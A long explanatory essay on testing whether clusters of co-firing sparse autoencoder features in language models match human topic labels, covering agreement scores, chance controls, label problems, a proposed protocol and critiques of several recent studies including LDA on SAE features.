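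The alternative is to score documents. Li and colleagues calculated what share of each cluster's features fired in a 256-token block and recorded which cluster had the highest share. They then counted how often each cluster ranked first for each type of document. Raw counts of active features would favour large clusters, since 2 per cent of a 1,000-feature cluster is 20 features, more than a 10-feature cluster contains.

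The share of a cluster's features that fire in a document corrects for the cluster's size but not for how often its features fire. Suppose each feature in one cluster fires in half of all documents, whatever the subject, while each feature in a sport cluster fires in 30 per cent of sports articles and 5 per cent of all documents. A typical sports article then has a share of 50 per cent for the first cluster and 30 per cent for the sport cluster, so it is assigned to the wrong cluster. A simple remedy is to subtract each cluster's average share across documents and divide by the standard deviation. This also helps with small clusters, whose shares vary more by chance. In a cluster of four features that each fire independently in 5 per cent of documents, at least one feature fires in 19 per cent of documents, giving a share of 25 per cent or more, whereas a cluster of 400 such features would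 almost never reach 25 per cent.

Scoring documents is usually better, because people assigned the labels to documents. It also lets you compare results between SAEs, which have different features but can process the same documents.

### Putting a number on the match

Suppose 300 documents have three labels, 100 documents each, and every document goes to the cluster with its highest standardised score:

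| | SPORTS | EDUCATION | SCIENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Cluster B | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Cluster C | 10 | 30 | 60 |

*Purity* is the share of documents that have the most common label of their cluster. With $n_{kj}$ for the number of documents in cluster $k$ with label $j$, and $N$ for the total,

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_j n_{kj} = \frac{80 + 60 + 60}{300} = 0.67$$

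*Normalised mutual information* (NMI), which already served as an affinity between features, can also compare the clusters $C$ with the labels $T$. This version divides the mutual information $I$ by the average of the two entropies:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(C,T)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,[H(C) + H(T)]} = \frac{0.287}{1.099} = 0.26$$

Purity (0.67) is higher than NMI (0.26) for two reasons. First, purity can't fall below the share of the most common label, which is a third here, although Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* lists its lower bound as 0. On a scale from a third to a perfect match, 0.67 is only halfway. Second, purity counts the documents that match their cluster's most common label, while NMI measures how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the label. Knowing that a document is in cluster A removes 42 per cent of that uncertainty. Clusters B and C remove only 18 per cent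 each, because a document in B still has a 30 per cent chance of being about science, so the average across the three clusters is 26 per cent.

The *Rand index* looks at pairs of documents. The 300 documents form 44,850 pairs. In 7,750 of them, the two documents share both a cluster and a label, and in 22,900 they share neither. Clusters and labels thus agree on 68 per cent of pairs. But many pairs would agree by chance, so Hubert and Arabie proposed a correction in 1985 that has the same form for any score:

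$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{expected score}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{expected score}}$$

The expected score is the average over random assignments that keep the cluster sizes and label counts fixed. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a label, $S_C$ the number that share a cluster, $S_T$ the number that share a label, and $P$ the number of all pairs. The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) is then

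$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - S_C S_T/P}{\tfrac{1}{2}(S_C + S_T) - S_C S_T/P} = \frac{7{,}750 - 4{,}917}{14{,}850 - 4{,}917} = 0.29$$

In *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009) derived the corresponding correction for mutual information, which gives *adjusted mutual information* (AMI). Both adjusted scores are 1 for a perfect match and average 0 for random clusters.

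Comparing the three clusters with 100 random clusters of three documents each shows why the correction is necessary. The middle column shows the result of merging clusters B and C.

| Measure | Clusters A, B and C | B and C merged | 100 random clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Adjusted mutual information | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0 |
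| Rand index | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0 |

Purity and the uncorrected Rand index are nearly the same for the real clusters as for the random ones. Vinh and colleagues also generated 10,000 random clusterings for each number of clusters and found that NMI and the Rand index rose on average as the number of clusters increased, while the ARI stayed close to zero. This increase matters for SAE features because some pipelines produce hundreds of clusters.

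After the merger, a document's cluster no longer helps to tell education from science, yet NMI and AMI both go up, so correcting for chance doesn't solve the problem. The merger reduces the mutual information from 0.287 to 0.253, but it reduces the entropy of the clusters, and so the denominator, by a larger proportion. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, describe this dependence on the algorithm's own output as one of two biases in NMI. If one divides by the entropy of the labels alone, the score falls from 0.26 to 0.23, as it should. The other bias is that NMI leaves out the information in the table of counts itself, which one needs to get from a cluster to a label. When Jerdee and colleagues corrected both biases, they reached different conclusions about which community detection algorithms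 work best. Leiden is a community detection algorithm, so a comparison of clustering methods on SAE features could go wrong in the same way.

AMI suits labels of very unequal size and ARI suits labels of similar size, but neither is enough alone, so a paper should also print the table of counts. In this example, the table shows that the clusters recover sport fairly well but confuse education with science.

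### Predicting the labels of new documents

Agreement scores require every document to have exactly one cluster, so a document with nearly equal scores for sport and business counts the same as one with a high score for sport and none for business. Training a classifier to predict the label from all of a document's cluster scores keeps this information. The classifier is then tested on documents that weren't used to build the clusters or train it. Logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score, is enough. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each label, because always guessing the most common label then scores no better than always guessing any other.

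Li and colleagues used this design with an 80–20 split, but to predict a feature's cluster from its direction in activation space. Their result concerns how features lie relative to each other. A test of topics has to predict the labels of documents, and it needs at least four versions of the classifier, each with different inputs:

- the cluster scores
- the best single feature, chosen on the training documents
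- all features
- the word counts of the same stretches of text

Comparing the cluster scores with the best single feature and with word counts tests the claim that topics are encoded as sets of features. Comparing them with a classifier trained on all features shows how much topic information the clustering discards. A cluster's score is the average of its features' ones and zeros, so a linear classifier on all features can in principle reproduce any linear classifier on cluster scores. It may still do worse on new documents, because it has to fit 16,384 weights per label where the cluster version might fit eight. If the clusters do better than all features, it may simply be because eight weights are easier to learn from a small collection.

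The size of the test set limits what the comparison can show. An 80–20 split of 1,800 articles leaves 360 for testing. At an accuracy of 80 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about four percentage points, so a two-point lead for the clusters would be hard to interpret.

### What the clusters have to beat

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels among the documents many times and compute the score for each shuffle. Any earlier step that used the labels has to be repeated with the shuffled labels too. This control only rules out chance. Li and colleagues shuffled cluster assignments to test whether features that fire together also lie close together, and the real agreement was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled average. The number of standard deviations depends heavily on the amount of data. The score for the 300 documents in the example is about 60 standard deviations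 above chance. With 3,000 documents in the same proportions, it would be about 600 above, but NMI would still be 0.26.

Random clusters are a more demanding control. Researchers can build them by sorting features into bands by how often they fire, then replacing each member of a cluster with a random feature from the same band. The new clusters match the real ones in size and firing frequency but ignore co-firing. They can still predict topics to some extent. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 features respond to sport, each firing in 60 per cent of sports articles and 10 per cent of others, while the remaining 900 fire in 10 per cent of articles on any topic. A random group of 100 features contains about ten sport features. On average, 15 features in the group fire in a sports article and 10 in any other, with a standard deviation of about 3 if they fire independently. A classifier can make good use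 of that difference and can combine many such groups, so predicting topics better than chance isn't evidence that the grouping is right.

Researchers should also compare the clusters with the results of methods that don't use the language model's internal activations. Ordinary LDA on the words of the same documents is a natural comparison for LDA on SAE features, which Zheng and colleagues also ran, because with the same number of topics only the vocabulary changes. Another option is to cluster text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate neural network computes to summarise whole documents.

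In the Japanese-language paper *文書埋め込みとクラスタリングを組み合わせたトピック分析手法の提案*, Fujita, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) used AMI to compare seven methods with human labels on four collections. On 20 Newsgroups (20 labels, with an average of 135 words per document), LDA scored 0.378 and their own embedding-clustering method scored 0.601. SAE clusters with an AMI of 0.3 on this collection would beat any shuffle but do worse than LDA, which works from word counts.

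On news headlines averaging five words, LDA fell to 0.038, while a related method that models pairs of words appearing together reached 0.350 and the embeddings reached 0.492. Comparing SAE clusters only with LDA on short texts could therefore easily suggest that the features contain much more topic information than the words do, when LDA was just a poor model of the words. The embeddings show how much topic information another network can extract from the text, but not whether the language model under study represents the same information.

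These comparisons should use several SAEs, because retraining an SAE with a different random seed or width gives a somewhat different dictionary. If two SAEs assign the same documents to very different clusters, a good match between one SAE's clusters and the human labels may be an accident of its training. The ARI between the two assignments measures how well they agree, without requiring the SAEs' features to be paired.

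In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) clustered 2,048 SAE features from GPT-2 Small. For each feature, they built a graph of the tokens that often appear near its strong activations, linking tokens that appear together. They compared the graphs using a method modelled on the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, which repeatedly updates each point's label using its neighbours' labels, and sorted the features into ten clusters. Their labels were types of token, such as punctuation or letters, not topics.

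| Basis of the clusters | Overall purity |
|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.760 |
| Similarity of feature directions | 0.754 |
| Counts of the feature's top tokens | 0.854 |

A purity of 0.760, the token graphs' score, is only slightly above the base rate. When the team clustered features by direction, all ten clusters consisted mostly of "symbolic" features, which are associated with punctuation. Purity then equals the share of symbolic features, so putting all 2,048 features in a single cluster would also have scored 0.754. Compared with that baseline, the token graphs put about 12 more features in a cluster where their label is the majority, and plain token counts put about 205 more. Counts have an advantage because the labels themselves come from the top tokens. Even so, the graphs' purity rose slightly when the team shuffled the labels of the points inside them.

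Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues put more weight on the one cluster in which alphabetic features were the most common type, at 51.6 per cent. Clustering by direction produced no such cluster, so they report its alphabetic purity as zero. They describe their method as a complement to token counts, not a replacement, which seems fair.

Stable clusters also aren't necessarily good ones. Their study reports an ARI of 0.944 between the original clusters and those from a check on Python code. But according to its appendix, the check reused the original table of similarities and left out only the 18 features that didn't pass the selection on the code, so near-identical clusters were almost guaranteed.

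### Problems with the labels

Labels often record a text's source rather than its topic. Li and colleagues used the names of the subsets of the Pile, a large collection of training text, as labels. One of their three clusters was most active on chat comments and parliamentary proceedings. Both are conversational but have little subject matter in common, so the cluster probably reflects style or format. Comparing texts within a single source, such as one newspaper, removes much of this ambiguity, though a newspaper's sections can also differ in style.

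A story can also cover several topics, which a single label doesn't show. If the editors filed the story about the midfielder's contract under SPORTS and a method assigns it to a business cluster, every score above counts this as an error. Where possible, annotators should answer a yes-or-no question for each topic, and the researcher should test each topic separately.

Broad topics can also contain narrower ones. 20 Newsgroups labels gun policy and Middle East politics separately, so a method that groups both under politics gets a lower score, even though that grouping is reasonable. Scoring the clusters against both the narrow and the broad labels shows which level they match.

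Finally, people disagree about labels. Stanford NLP recommends a gold standard on which human judges agree well, but news sections usually reflect a single editor's decision, so we don't know whether a second editor would have agreed. Wrong labels can lower scores substantially. If a clustering recovers three true topics perfectly but 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other two topics, its NMI would be only 0.64. Comparing two people's labels for the same documents, using the same score, gives a realistic idea of how high a method could score.

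### A finer grouping or a failed match?

A score can be low because the clusters are more detailed than the labels. If six clusters of 50 documents split each of three labels in half, purity is 1, but NMI is 0.76 and ARI is 0.57. Measuring the uncertainty in each direction helps identify this case. The cluster determines the label, but each label still leaves two possible clusters. When the match has failed, considerable uncertainty remains in both directions. Many small clusters remove some of the uncertainty about the label by chance (39 per cent for the 100 random clusters above), so this check also needs the comparison with shuffled labels.

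A clean split doesn't show that the finer groups are meaningful, because a random split of the sports articles would also produce two pure halves. A meaningful division should reappear with another SAE seed, and it should match distinctions that people recognise without having seen the clusters. For example, annotators could sort the sports articles into subtopics, and the researcher could then compute the AMI between those subtopics and the clusters within sport alone.

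Clusters that cut across the human labels need a similar test. A researcher can read half of a cluster's articles and write a short description of their topic, such as "labour disputes". Annotators then judge whether that description fits each of the remaining articles, which are mixed with articles from other clusters, without knowing which cluster each came from. Asking people whether a cluster's features seem to belong together isn't enough, because a coherent list of features may still be a poor guide to what new documents are about.

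Kato and Kobayashi (2026) saw roughly two dense regions for each label on a two-dimensional map of the articles they studied, made with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data. They suggest that the model's topics may be finer than human categories. That is possible, but they had chosen eight topics for three labels, so some splitting was likely, and the paper has no finer labels to compare the regions with. UMAP pictures are also weak evidence. *Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder features focusing on topics in sentences* reports that co-firing clusters looked cohesive on such a map even though their correspondence with topic labels was limited.

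### A protocol to fix in advance

Nearly every step described so far involves a choice, and trying more options makes a false success more likely. A researcher who tries 20 independent settings, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false success, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one. Publishing the following plan before looking at any results would prevent this. The numbers in the plan are suggestions, but the researcher should settle on definite ones.

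1. **Documents.** Collect 6,000 articles from one publisher, with equal numbers for each broad topic and narrower labels within each. Use the first 256 tokens of each article. Remove near-duplicates. Two people label every test article independently, without seeing any clusters.
2. **Split.** Use 3,000 articles to build the clusters, with their labels hidden, 1,500 to train classifiers and 1,500 for a single final test. Keep all stories about the same event in the same part. At 80 per cent accuracy, 1,500 test articles give a margin of error of about two points.
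3. **Clusters.** Choose one layer, one firing threshold, one affinity measure and one clustering algorithm with all its settings. Apply them to six SAEs, made from three seeds at each of two widths. If a frequency filter removes features before clustering, keep those features available for the single-feature classifier.
4. **Scores.** Compute the share of each cluster's features that fire in each article, standardised with the averages and standard deviations from the first 3,000 articles. Report AMI, ARI, the table of counts and balanced accuracy, along with the agreement between the two annotators.
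5. **Controls.** Run 1,000 label shuffles and 1,000 sets of random clusters with matching sizes and firing frequencies. Cluster the same articles with a word-based topic model suited to their length and with text embeddings, using the same number of groups. Train classifiers on the best single feature, all features and word counts. Add one on sets of features that predict the topics equally well one by one but have no special tendency to co-fire.
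6. **Statistical claim.** Count it as supported if the AMI is higher than for 99 per cent of the random clusterings in at least five of the six SAEs. If the word-based topic model scores higher still, the claim stands, but the clusters are a poorer guide to topics than the words.
7. **Representational claim.** Count it as supported if cluster scores predict labels at least three points better than the best single feature, word counts and the sets without co-firing, and if the 95 per cent interval for each difference excludes zero.
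8. **Finer topics.** Test them only against the narrower labels from step 1. If the researcher notices an unexpected theme in the clusters, it becomes a hypothesis for a new set of articles and can't rescue a failed match in this one.

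## What have studies that cluster co-firing features found?

Clusters of co-firing features separate very broad kinds of text, such as computer code and English prose. There is much less evidence that they also separate topics as narrow as sport. Li and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment, which they released as a preprint in 2024 and published in the journal *Entropy* in 2025. They wanted to know whether features that fire together also have similar directions in activation space, much as brain cells with related functions often sit near each other. They did not set out to test a hypothesis about topics.

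### Code, mathematics and English prose

Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which features fired in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at layer 12, about halfway through the model. The SAE has about 16,000 features, with an average of 41 active per token (its L0). They took up to 1,024 tokens from each document and split them into blocks of 256, giving at most 200,000 blocks. They counted a feature as firing in a block if its activation exceeded 1 on at least one token. They then counted how often features fired in the same block, converted these counts into affinities, using the phi coefficient for the main results, and ran spectral clustering with a standard library's default settings.

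With two clusters, the features split into roughly equal halves, one most active on code and mathematics and the other on English. With three, the code and mathematics cluster stayed largely intact, while the English cluster split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. The Pile also contains novels and encyclopaedia articles, which don't clearly fit any of the three clusters.

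The code and mathematics cluster also appeared with each of the other four affinity measures, so it doesn't depend on the choice of phi. Li and colleagues don't claim this for the split between dialogue and scientific papers.

Dividing some 16,000 features into three clusters leaves more than 5,000 in each on average, so a single cluster could contain features for sport, cooking and politics. The clusters are this coarse partly because some subjects are more common in the texts than others. Suppose code makes up 30 per cent of the blocks and sport 3 per cent, and each subject's features fire in half the blocks on that subject and in 2 per cent of the rest. Two code features then have a phi of 0.35, but two sport features have a phi of only 0.20, although they are just as specific. There are probably also far more features for code than for sport. An algorithm that splits the features into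 only two or three clusters, and has to cut as little affinity as possible, will therefore separate code from prose long before it separates sport from politics.

The experiment doesn't show whether a sport cluster exists, because these settings were very unlikely to produce one. Running the same method on newspaper articles alone, with more clusters, would be a better test.

### Co-firing features have similar directions

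To rule out chance, Li and colleagues tested their clusters in two ways against the assumption that features that fire together have directions scattered uniformly through activation space.

First, they clustered the features again using only their directions, with cosine similarity as the affinity. They then computed the adjusted mutual information between these clusters and the co-firing clusters. This is the score that was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled clusters.

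Second, they took the classifier that predicts a feature's co-firing cluster from its direction and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on random directions. The classifier trained on real directions was more accurate by 74 standard deviations.

Chance clearly can't explain either result, but the number of standard deviations above chance grows with the amount of data. The second test held back a fifth of the features, about 3,300. With two equal clusters, guessing would get 50 per cent of them right, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. A classifier with a mediocre 60 per cent accuracy would therefore be 11 standard deviations above chance. The paper gives the actual accuracies and agreement scores only in charts, and its abstract limits the finding to clusters at a "coarse enough scale".

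In the appendix, the team paired each feature with the features whose directions were most similar to its own and computed phi for each pair. These pairs co-fired more than random pairs did, and the difference was larger at layer 12 than at layer 0, the first layer. Features with similar directions therefore tend to co-fire at the level of individual features, not only in groups of thousands, although some of the pairs may be fragments of one broad feature that the SAE has split.

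None of these tests uses a document label, so they provide no direct evidence about topics. The groups appear in the feature directions as well as in the table of co-firing counts, so they are more than a pattern in that one table. But word statistics could still explain them. Word2vec and GloVe, older methods that learn a direction for each word from the words that appear around it, also put words from similar contexts close together. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explained why the structure forms.

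### A chart of sources, without a score

Li and colleagues link the three clusters to kinds of text with a bar chart based on 10,000 documents from the Pile. For each source in the Pile, the chart shows how often each cluster had a larger share of its features firing in a block of text than the other two clusters did.

They named the clusters after looking at this chart, so it can't also serve as a test of the names. A test would have required predicting which cluster would come first most often in each source, then checking the prediction on other documents. The team also gave no agreement score, and a chart like this can make the match look closer than it is. For example, three equally common sources might each have their own cluster that comes first in 60 per cent of blocks, while the other two clusters come first in 20 per cent each. The tallest bar would be in the right place for every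 source, but the normalised mutual information between clusters and sources would be only 0.14.

I still expect the code and mathematics cluster to pass a proper test. Code has its own vocabulary, punctuation and layout, and the team built the clusters without using the source names. I am less sure about the other two clusters, where a good score might reflect format more than subject.

### Families of features in text embeddings

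*Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, describes SAEs trained on text embeddings instead of a language model's activations at each token. It reports that the features of these SAEs scored higher on interpretability than those of SAEs trained on language model activations. It also proposes that the features form "feature families", hierarchical clusters of related concepts.

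Its method reorders the table of joint firings into block-diagonal form. When features in the same family are listed next to each other, the high counts form squares along the diagonal and most other entries are close to zero, which means that features fire mostly with members of their own family. Clusters from a language model would be easier to defend if their table showed the same pattern.

An embedding covers a whole text, so its features describe whole documents and nobody has to choose a window. This makes embeddings convenient for studying topics, but a language model may organise topics differently because it has to predict the next token. A hierarchy of features also fits the co-firing hypothesis only partly. If a family contains a general astronomy feature and narrower features for black holes and comets, the general feature might identify the topic by itself.

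### Grammatical clusters and conceptual clusters

Kato and Kobayashi looked directly for topics in a 2025 Fuzzy System Symposium paper. They used an SAE to decompose a language model's intermediate activations into features, then clustered the features by co-occurrence. Broadly, some clusters captured grammar and others captured concepts. The published abstract doesn't specify the model, the layer, the topics or the number of clusters.

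The grammatical clusters are compatible with the hypothesis that topics are sets of co-firing features, because such sets can also represent other things. But they show that co-firing alone can't identify a topic, so a researcher who finds a tight cluster needs another way to decide what it represents. Relying on labels for this can be misleading. For example, sports reports often quote players and coaches, so a cluster for quoted speech could match the label SPORTS fairly well without having anything to do with sport.

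Kato and Kobayashi report a "limited but consistent" match between clusters and topics in their second clustering, which covered only the features that depended strongly on the topic. The abstract doesn't define "consistent", which might mean that every topic had a matching cluster or that the match held when the settings changed.

*Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder features focusing on topics in sentences* reports a similar experiment using spectral clustering on SAEs from various layers. Only its abstract is public. It mentions no selection of features by topic, and if there was none, this is the fairer test. The abstract describes the correspondence with topic labels as limited. The two experiments may have used different documents and labels, so we can't attribute the difference in wording to feature selection.

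Kato and Kobayashi presented *An Analysis of Document Topic Features in a Large Language Model Using a Sparse Autoencoder* at the International Symposium on Advanced Intelligent Systems in November 2025. Its findings are known mainly from one sentence in the 2026 paper by 加藤 and 小林, who write that the earlier work analysed several layers and found only limited qualitative differences between them. They give this as a reason for studying only the 19th layer in 2026.

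That is a little surprising, since features in early layers often respond to single tokens, and Li and colleagues found a weaker link between co-firing and direction at layer 0 than at layer 12. The findings are compatible if the 2025 talk covered only middle and late layers, or if the layers differed in how well their clusters matched topics but not in what the clusters looked like. Li and colleagues also measured how strongly features clump together at each layer, but they interpret the measure inconsistently. They define a higher "clustering entropy" as more clumping, yet they cite a reduced value in the middle layers as a sign that features clump most there.

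### Does choosing features by topic make the match circular?

Partly, yes, and how much depends on how topic-specific the selected features are. Suppose three topics are equally common, and each selected feature fires more often in one topic than in the other two but is otherwise independent of the rest. The affinities between the features then follow from the firing rates alone:

| Firing rate in own topic | Firing rate in each other topic | Phi, two features of the same topic | Phi, features of different topics |
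|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| 20% | 15% | 0.004 | −0.002 |

With 1,800 documents, the phi of two unrelated features typically differs from zero by about 0.02. At the rates in the top row, almost any clustering algorithm would therefore recover the three topics nearly perfectly. At the rates in the bottom row, each link is too weak to distinguish from chance, and an algorithm could at best detect a faint pattern by combining hundreds of links.

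The 2025 abstract describes the match as "limited". If the selected features had been as topic-specific as those in the top row, the match should have been close to perfect. Perhaps most of them were only mildly specific, or the algorithm grouped them by something else, such as style. Whatever the reason, a limited match is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the features were selected in a way that favours a match.

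Luck can add to the problem. Suppose 5,000 features each fire in 90 of the 1,800 documents, chosen at random, so none is related to a topic. A researcher picks the 250 that fire most often in the 600 sports articles and labels them sport features. In those same documents, a typical sports article activates about 16 of them, and a typical article on another subject about 11. In new documents, both averages would be 12.5. A clustering algorithm would recover only part of this group, because the links between its members are tiny, but any match it found would be false.

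Held-out documents solve the problem of luck if the researcher divides the collection into three parts and uses the first to select the features, the second to cluster them without labels, and the third to compare the clusters with the topics. In the example, the supposed sport features would fire no more often on sport documents than on others in the second and third parts.

The affinities in the table would also appear in new documents, however, so the researcher has to hold out labels as well. For example, the researcher could select features by how strongly they depend on the broad labels SPORTS, EDUCATION and SCIENCE, then compare the clusters with labels for football, tennis and athletics within the sports articles. A match would be a real finding because the selection did not use the narrower labels.

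Another check is to measure co-firing within a single topic. The features in the table are independent once the topic is fixed, so their phi would be zero among sports articles alone. If the features in a real sport cluster still co-fire more than chance predicts within sports articles, something besides the shared label connects them. The connection might only be a subtopic, such as football injuries, but it wouldn't be a result of how the features were selected.

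The simplest approach would be to select features without labels. A researcher could count the documents in which a feature fires and divide by the number expected if its firings were scattered at random across the text. A low ratio means the feature is concentrated in certain documents, as a topic feature should be. Keeping only features with low ratios would tend to remove those for commas and common grammatical patterns. Some features for style or format would remain, but the selection would no longer favour the labels used in the test.

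### How fine are the topics, and which claim do they support?

The clusters that Li and colleagues describe correspond more to kinds of document than to topics. A biology paper and an astronomy paper would presumably activate the same cluster most, and so might a chat about football and a parliamentary debate about schools. Researchers who used topic labels looked for finer categories, but their public summaries report at most a limited match. 加藤 and 小林 wrote in 2026 that earlier work, including that of Li and colleagues, had not sufficiently tested how clusters correspond to topics.

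The statistical claim is very likely true for code versus prose, although Li and colleagues didn't compare their clusters with random groups of the same size and firing frequency. It remains open for topics in the ordinary sense. The symposium result depends partly on how the features were selected, and the abstract without such a selection reports the weaker match.

Testing the representational claim requires comparing clusters with single features and with word counts, and neither Li and colleagues nor the public abstracts report such a comparison. Sports and education articles from the same newspaper would make a harder test than code and prose, because they share most of their grammar and layout. Counting semicolons and curly brackets probably separates most code from most English, and a single feature for such symbols might do nearly as well. Li and colleagues also didn't test the causal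 claim, since they only observed which features fired and didn't remove a cluster from the activations to see whether the model's predictions changed. The abstracts don't describe such an intervention either.

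## What changes when each document can mix several groups of features?

The clustering algorithms described so far put each feature in at most one group, which is a poor fit for topics because the same feature can be relevant to several. A feature for sums of money, for example, fires on transfer fees in sports reports and on budgets in political ones. Documents can also mix topics, as in a story about a city council paying for a football stadium.

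LDA allows for both kinds of overlap, and two research groups have applied it to SAE features.

### How LDA works

Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, start from an imaginary process that writes each document at random:

1. Choose the number of words.
2. Choose the document's mixture of topics, for example 70 per cent sport and 30 per cent politics.
3. For each word, pick a topic according to the mixture, then pick a word from that topic's probability distribution over words.

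People don't write this way, and the process ignores word order. It is useful because an algorithm can work backwards from the finished documents to infer the topics and mixtures that probably produced them.

The items don't have to be words. Suppose they are features that fire, and two topics give four features these probabilities:

| Feature | Sport topic | Politics topic |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.1 |
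| Injury | 0.3 | 0 |
| Money | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Vote | 0 | 0.6 |

If the stadium story is 70 per cent sport, the chance that a given item is the money feature is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.23. Sport contributes 0.14 of this, so under LDA the probability that a money firing in this story comes from sport is 61 per cent. In a story that is only 10 per cent sport, the probability is 7 per cent.

In general, let $\theta_k$ be the share of topic $k$ in a document and $\beta_{k,w}$ the probability of item $w$ in that topic. A document with items $w_1, \dots, w_N$ then has the probability

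$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N \mid \alpha,\beta) = \int p(\theta \mid \alpha)\,\prod_{n=1}^{N}\,\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\,\beta_{k,w_n}\;d\theta$$

The sum gives the probability of one item under a particular mixture, the product combines all the items, and the integral averages over the possible mixtures. The mixtures follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$. Values of $\alpha$ well below 1 favour documents with one dominant topic, and values well above 1 favour even mixtures.

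The researcher chooses the number of topics, $K$, and the algorithm looks for topics that make the observed documents probable. This tends to put items that occur together in the same topic. Suppose items A and B always appear together, and so do C and D. A topic that gives A and B a probability of one half each produces A followed by B a quarter of the time. If A instead shared a topic equally with C, and B shared one equally with D, a document would have to mix both topics to contain A and B, and the probability of A followed by B would be at most one sixteenth.

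Blei and colleagues compare LDA with an older model that allows each document only one topic, a limit they consider too restrictive for many large collections. In a footnote, they "make no epistemological claims" about their topics beyond their usefulness in representing probability distributions over words. An LDA topic summarizes a table of counts, whatever items are counted.

The mixture of any single document is also uncertain. Jiang (2026), in *Moment-Based Inference for Regression with Latent Dirichlet Covariates*, points out that the mixture of a fixed-length document can't be reliably recovered from its own words, even if the topics are known exactly. For an even mixture of the two topics in the table, the estimate would typically be off by six or seven percentage points in a document of 100 items, and by about 20 points in a document of ten.

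LDA assumes that once the mixture is fixed, each item is drawn independently. Replacing words with features complicates this, because one token can activate dozens of features. The word "hamstring" might activate a feature for injuries, another for parts of the body and a third for medical terms, and LDA would treat these as three independent pieces of evidence. Features that respond to the same word can therefore end up in the same topic even if their subjects are otherwise unrelated.

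### Eight topics from 1,800 news articles

加藤 and 小林 presented their LDA study in March 2026 at the annual meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing, which published it without peer review. They removed web addresses, emoji and HTML tags from their 1,800 articles on education, science and sport. They then ran the first 256 tokens of each article through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which features of a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 19 were active.

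Each article thus became a set of features, so a feature that fired on 50 tokens counted the same as one that fired once. The team dropped very rare features and those that fired in more than 35 per cent of articles, then applied LDA to the rest.

To choose the number of topics, they trained a model with each even number from 2 to 20 and computed its perplexity, which measures the uncertainty in its predictions of each item. A perplexity of 500 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between 500 equally likely features. They chose eight topics because that was the "elbow", the point after which extra topics reduced perplexity only slightly.

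GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, named the topics. It first described each leading feature in at most three words, based on text snippets where the feature fired strongly. It then summarised the descriptions for each topic in at most ten words. The prompts included instructions to be conservative and to answer "unclear" if the evidence was weak.

| Topic | GPT-4o-mini's summary | Matching label |
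|---|---|---|
| 0 | sports, legal issues, and international events | SPORTS |
| 1 | education and economic policy themes | EDUCATION |
| 2 | sports and competition related contexts | SPORTS |
| 3 | semantic themes in discussions and achievements | none |
| 4 | semantic exploration of social and theoretical contexts | none |
| 5 | social issues and emotional narratives | none |
| 6 | educational and emotional engagement factors | EDUCATION |
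| 7 | astronomy and environmental science concepts | SCIENCE |

Some of these names are uninformative. "Discussions and achievements" could describe most newspaper articles, and a stricter reader might have called topic 3 unclear. The match for topic 0 is also doubtful. Its name begins with sports, but when 加藤 and 小林 averaged the topic mixtures of the articles in each section, topics 0 and 3 were rare overall and only weakly related to any label. Most of the other topics had a clearly higher average share in one section than in the rest. The evidence for a sport topic therefore comes mainly from topic 2.

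The team also measured how similar the topics were using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two topics give every feature the same probability and highest when they have no features in common. Topics 0 and 3 were relatively similar, as were 5 and 7, although 7 is about science and 5 is not. The two education topics were not similar to each other, and neither were the two sport topics. 加藤 and 小林 suggest that the model's topics may reflect style and nuance as well as subject.

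A simpler explanation is that a second topic with nearly the same features as the first would hardly improve LDA's fit, so if the algorithm uses two topics for sport, they should differ. Topics 0 and 3 may be similar because both are rare. LDA software usually smooths its estimates, which pulls topics with little data towards the same flat distribution.

In an appendix, the team repeated the analysis with three topics. Each article's three topic shares add up to one, so the article can be plotted as a point in a triangle. An article in a corner has only one topic, and an article on an edge mixes two with almost none of the third. Articles with different labels mostly fell in different regions, but near the edges rather than in the corners. 加藤 and 小林 conclude that single topics did not dominate documents and that the model represents a document by the relative contributions of several topics.

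The triangle shows that the LDA mixtures contain information about the labels, but it is weak evidence about how the model represents documents. A feature that fires in a third of all articles passes the filter, and LDA has to assign it to some topic. If 60 per cent of a sports article's features are specific to sport and the rest are common news features that LDA has put in another topic, the article will lie on an edge even if it is only about sport. The parameter $\alpha$, whose value the paper doesn't report, also affects how far articles lie from the corners.

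### Does the match with the labels mean anything?

LDA, like spectral clustering, returns as many groups as the user specifies. It would return eight topics even if each feature's firings were shuffled among the 1,800 articles, and GPT-4o-mini could probably name some of them. The topics therefore support the hypothesis only if they match the labels better than a suitable baseline does.

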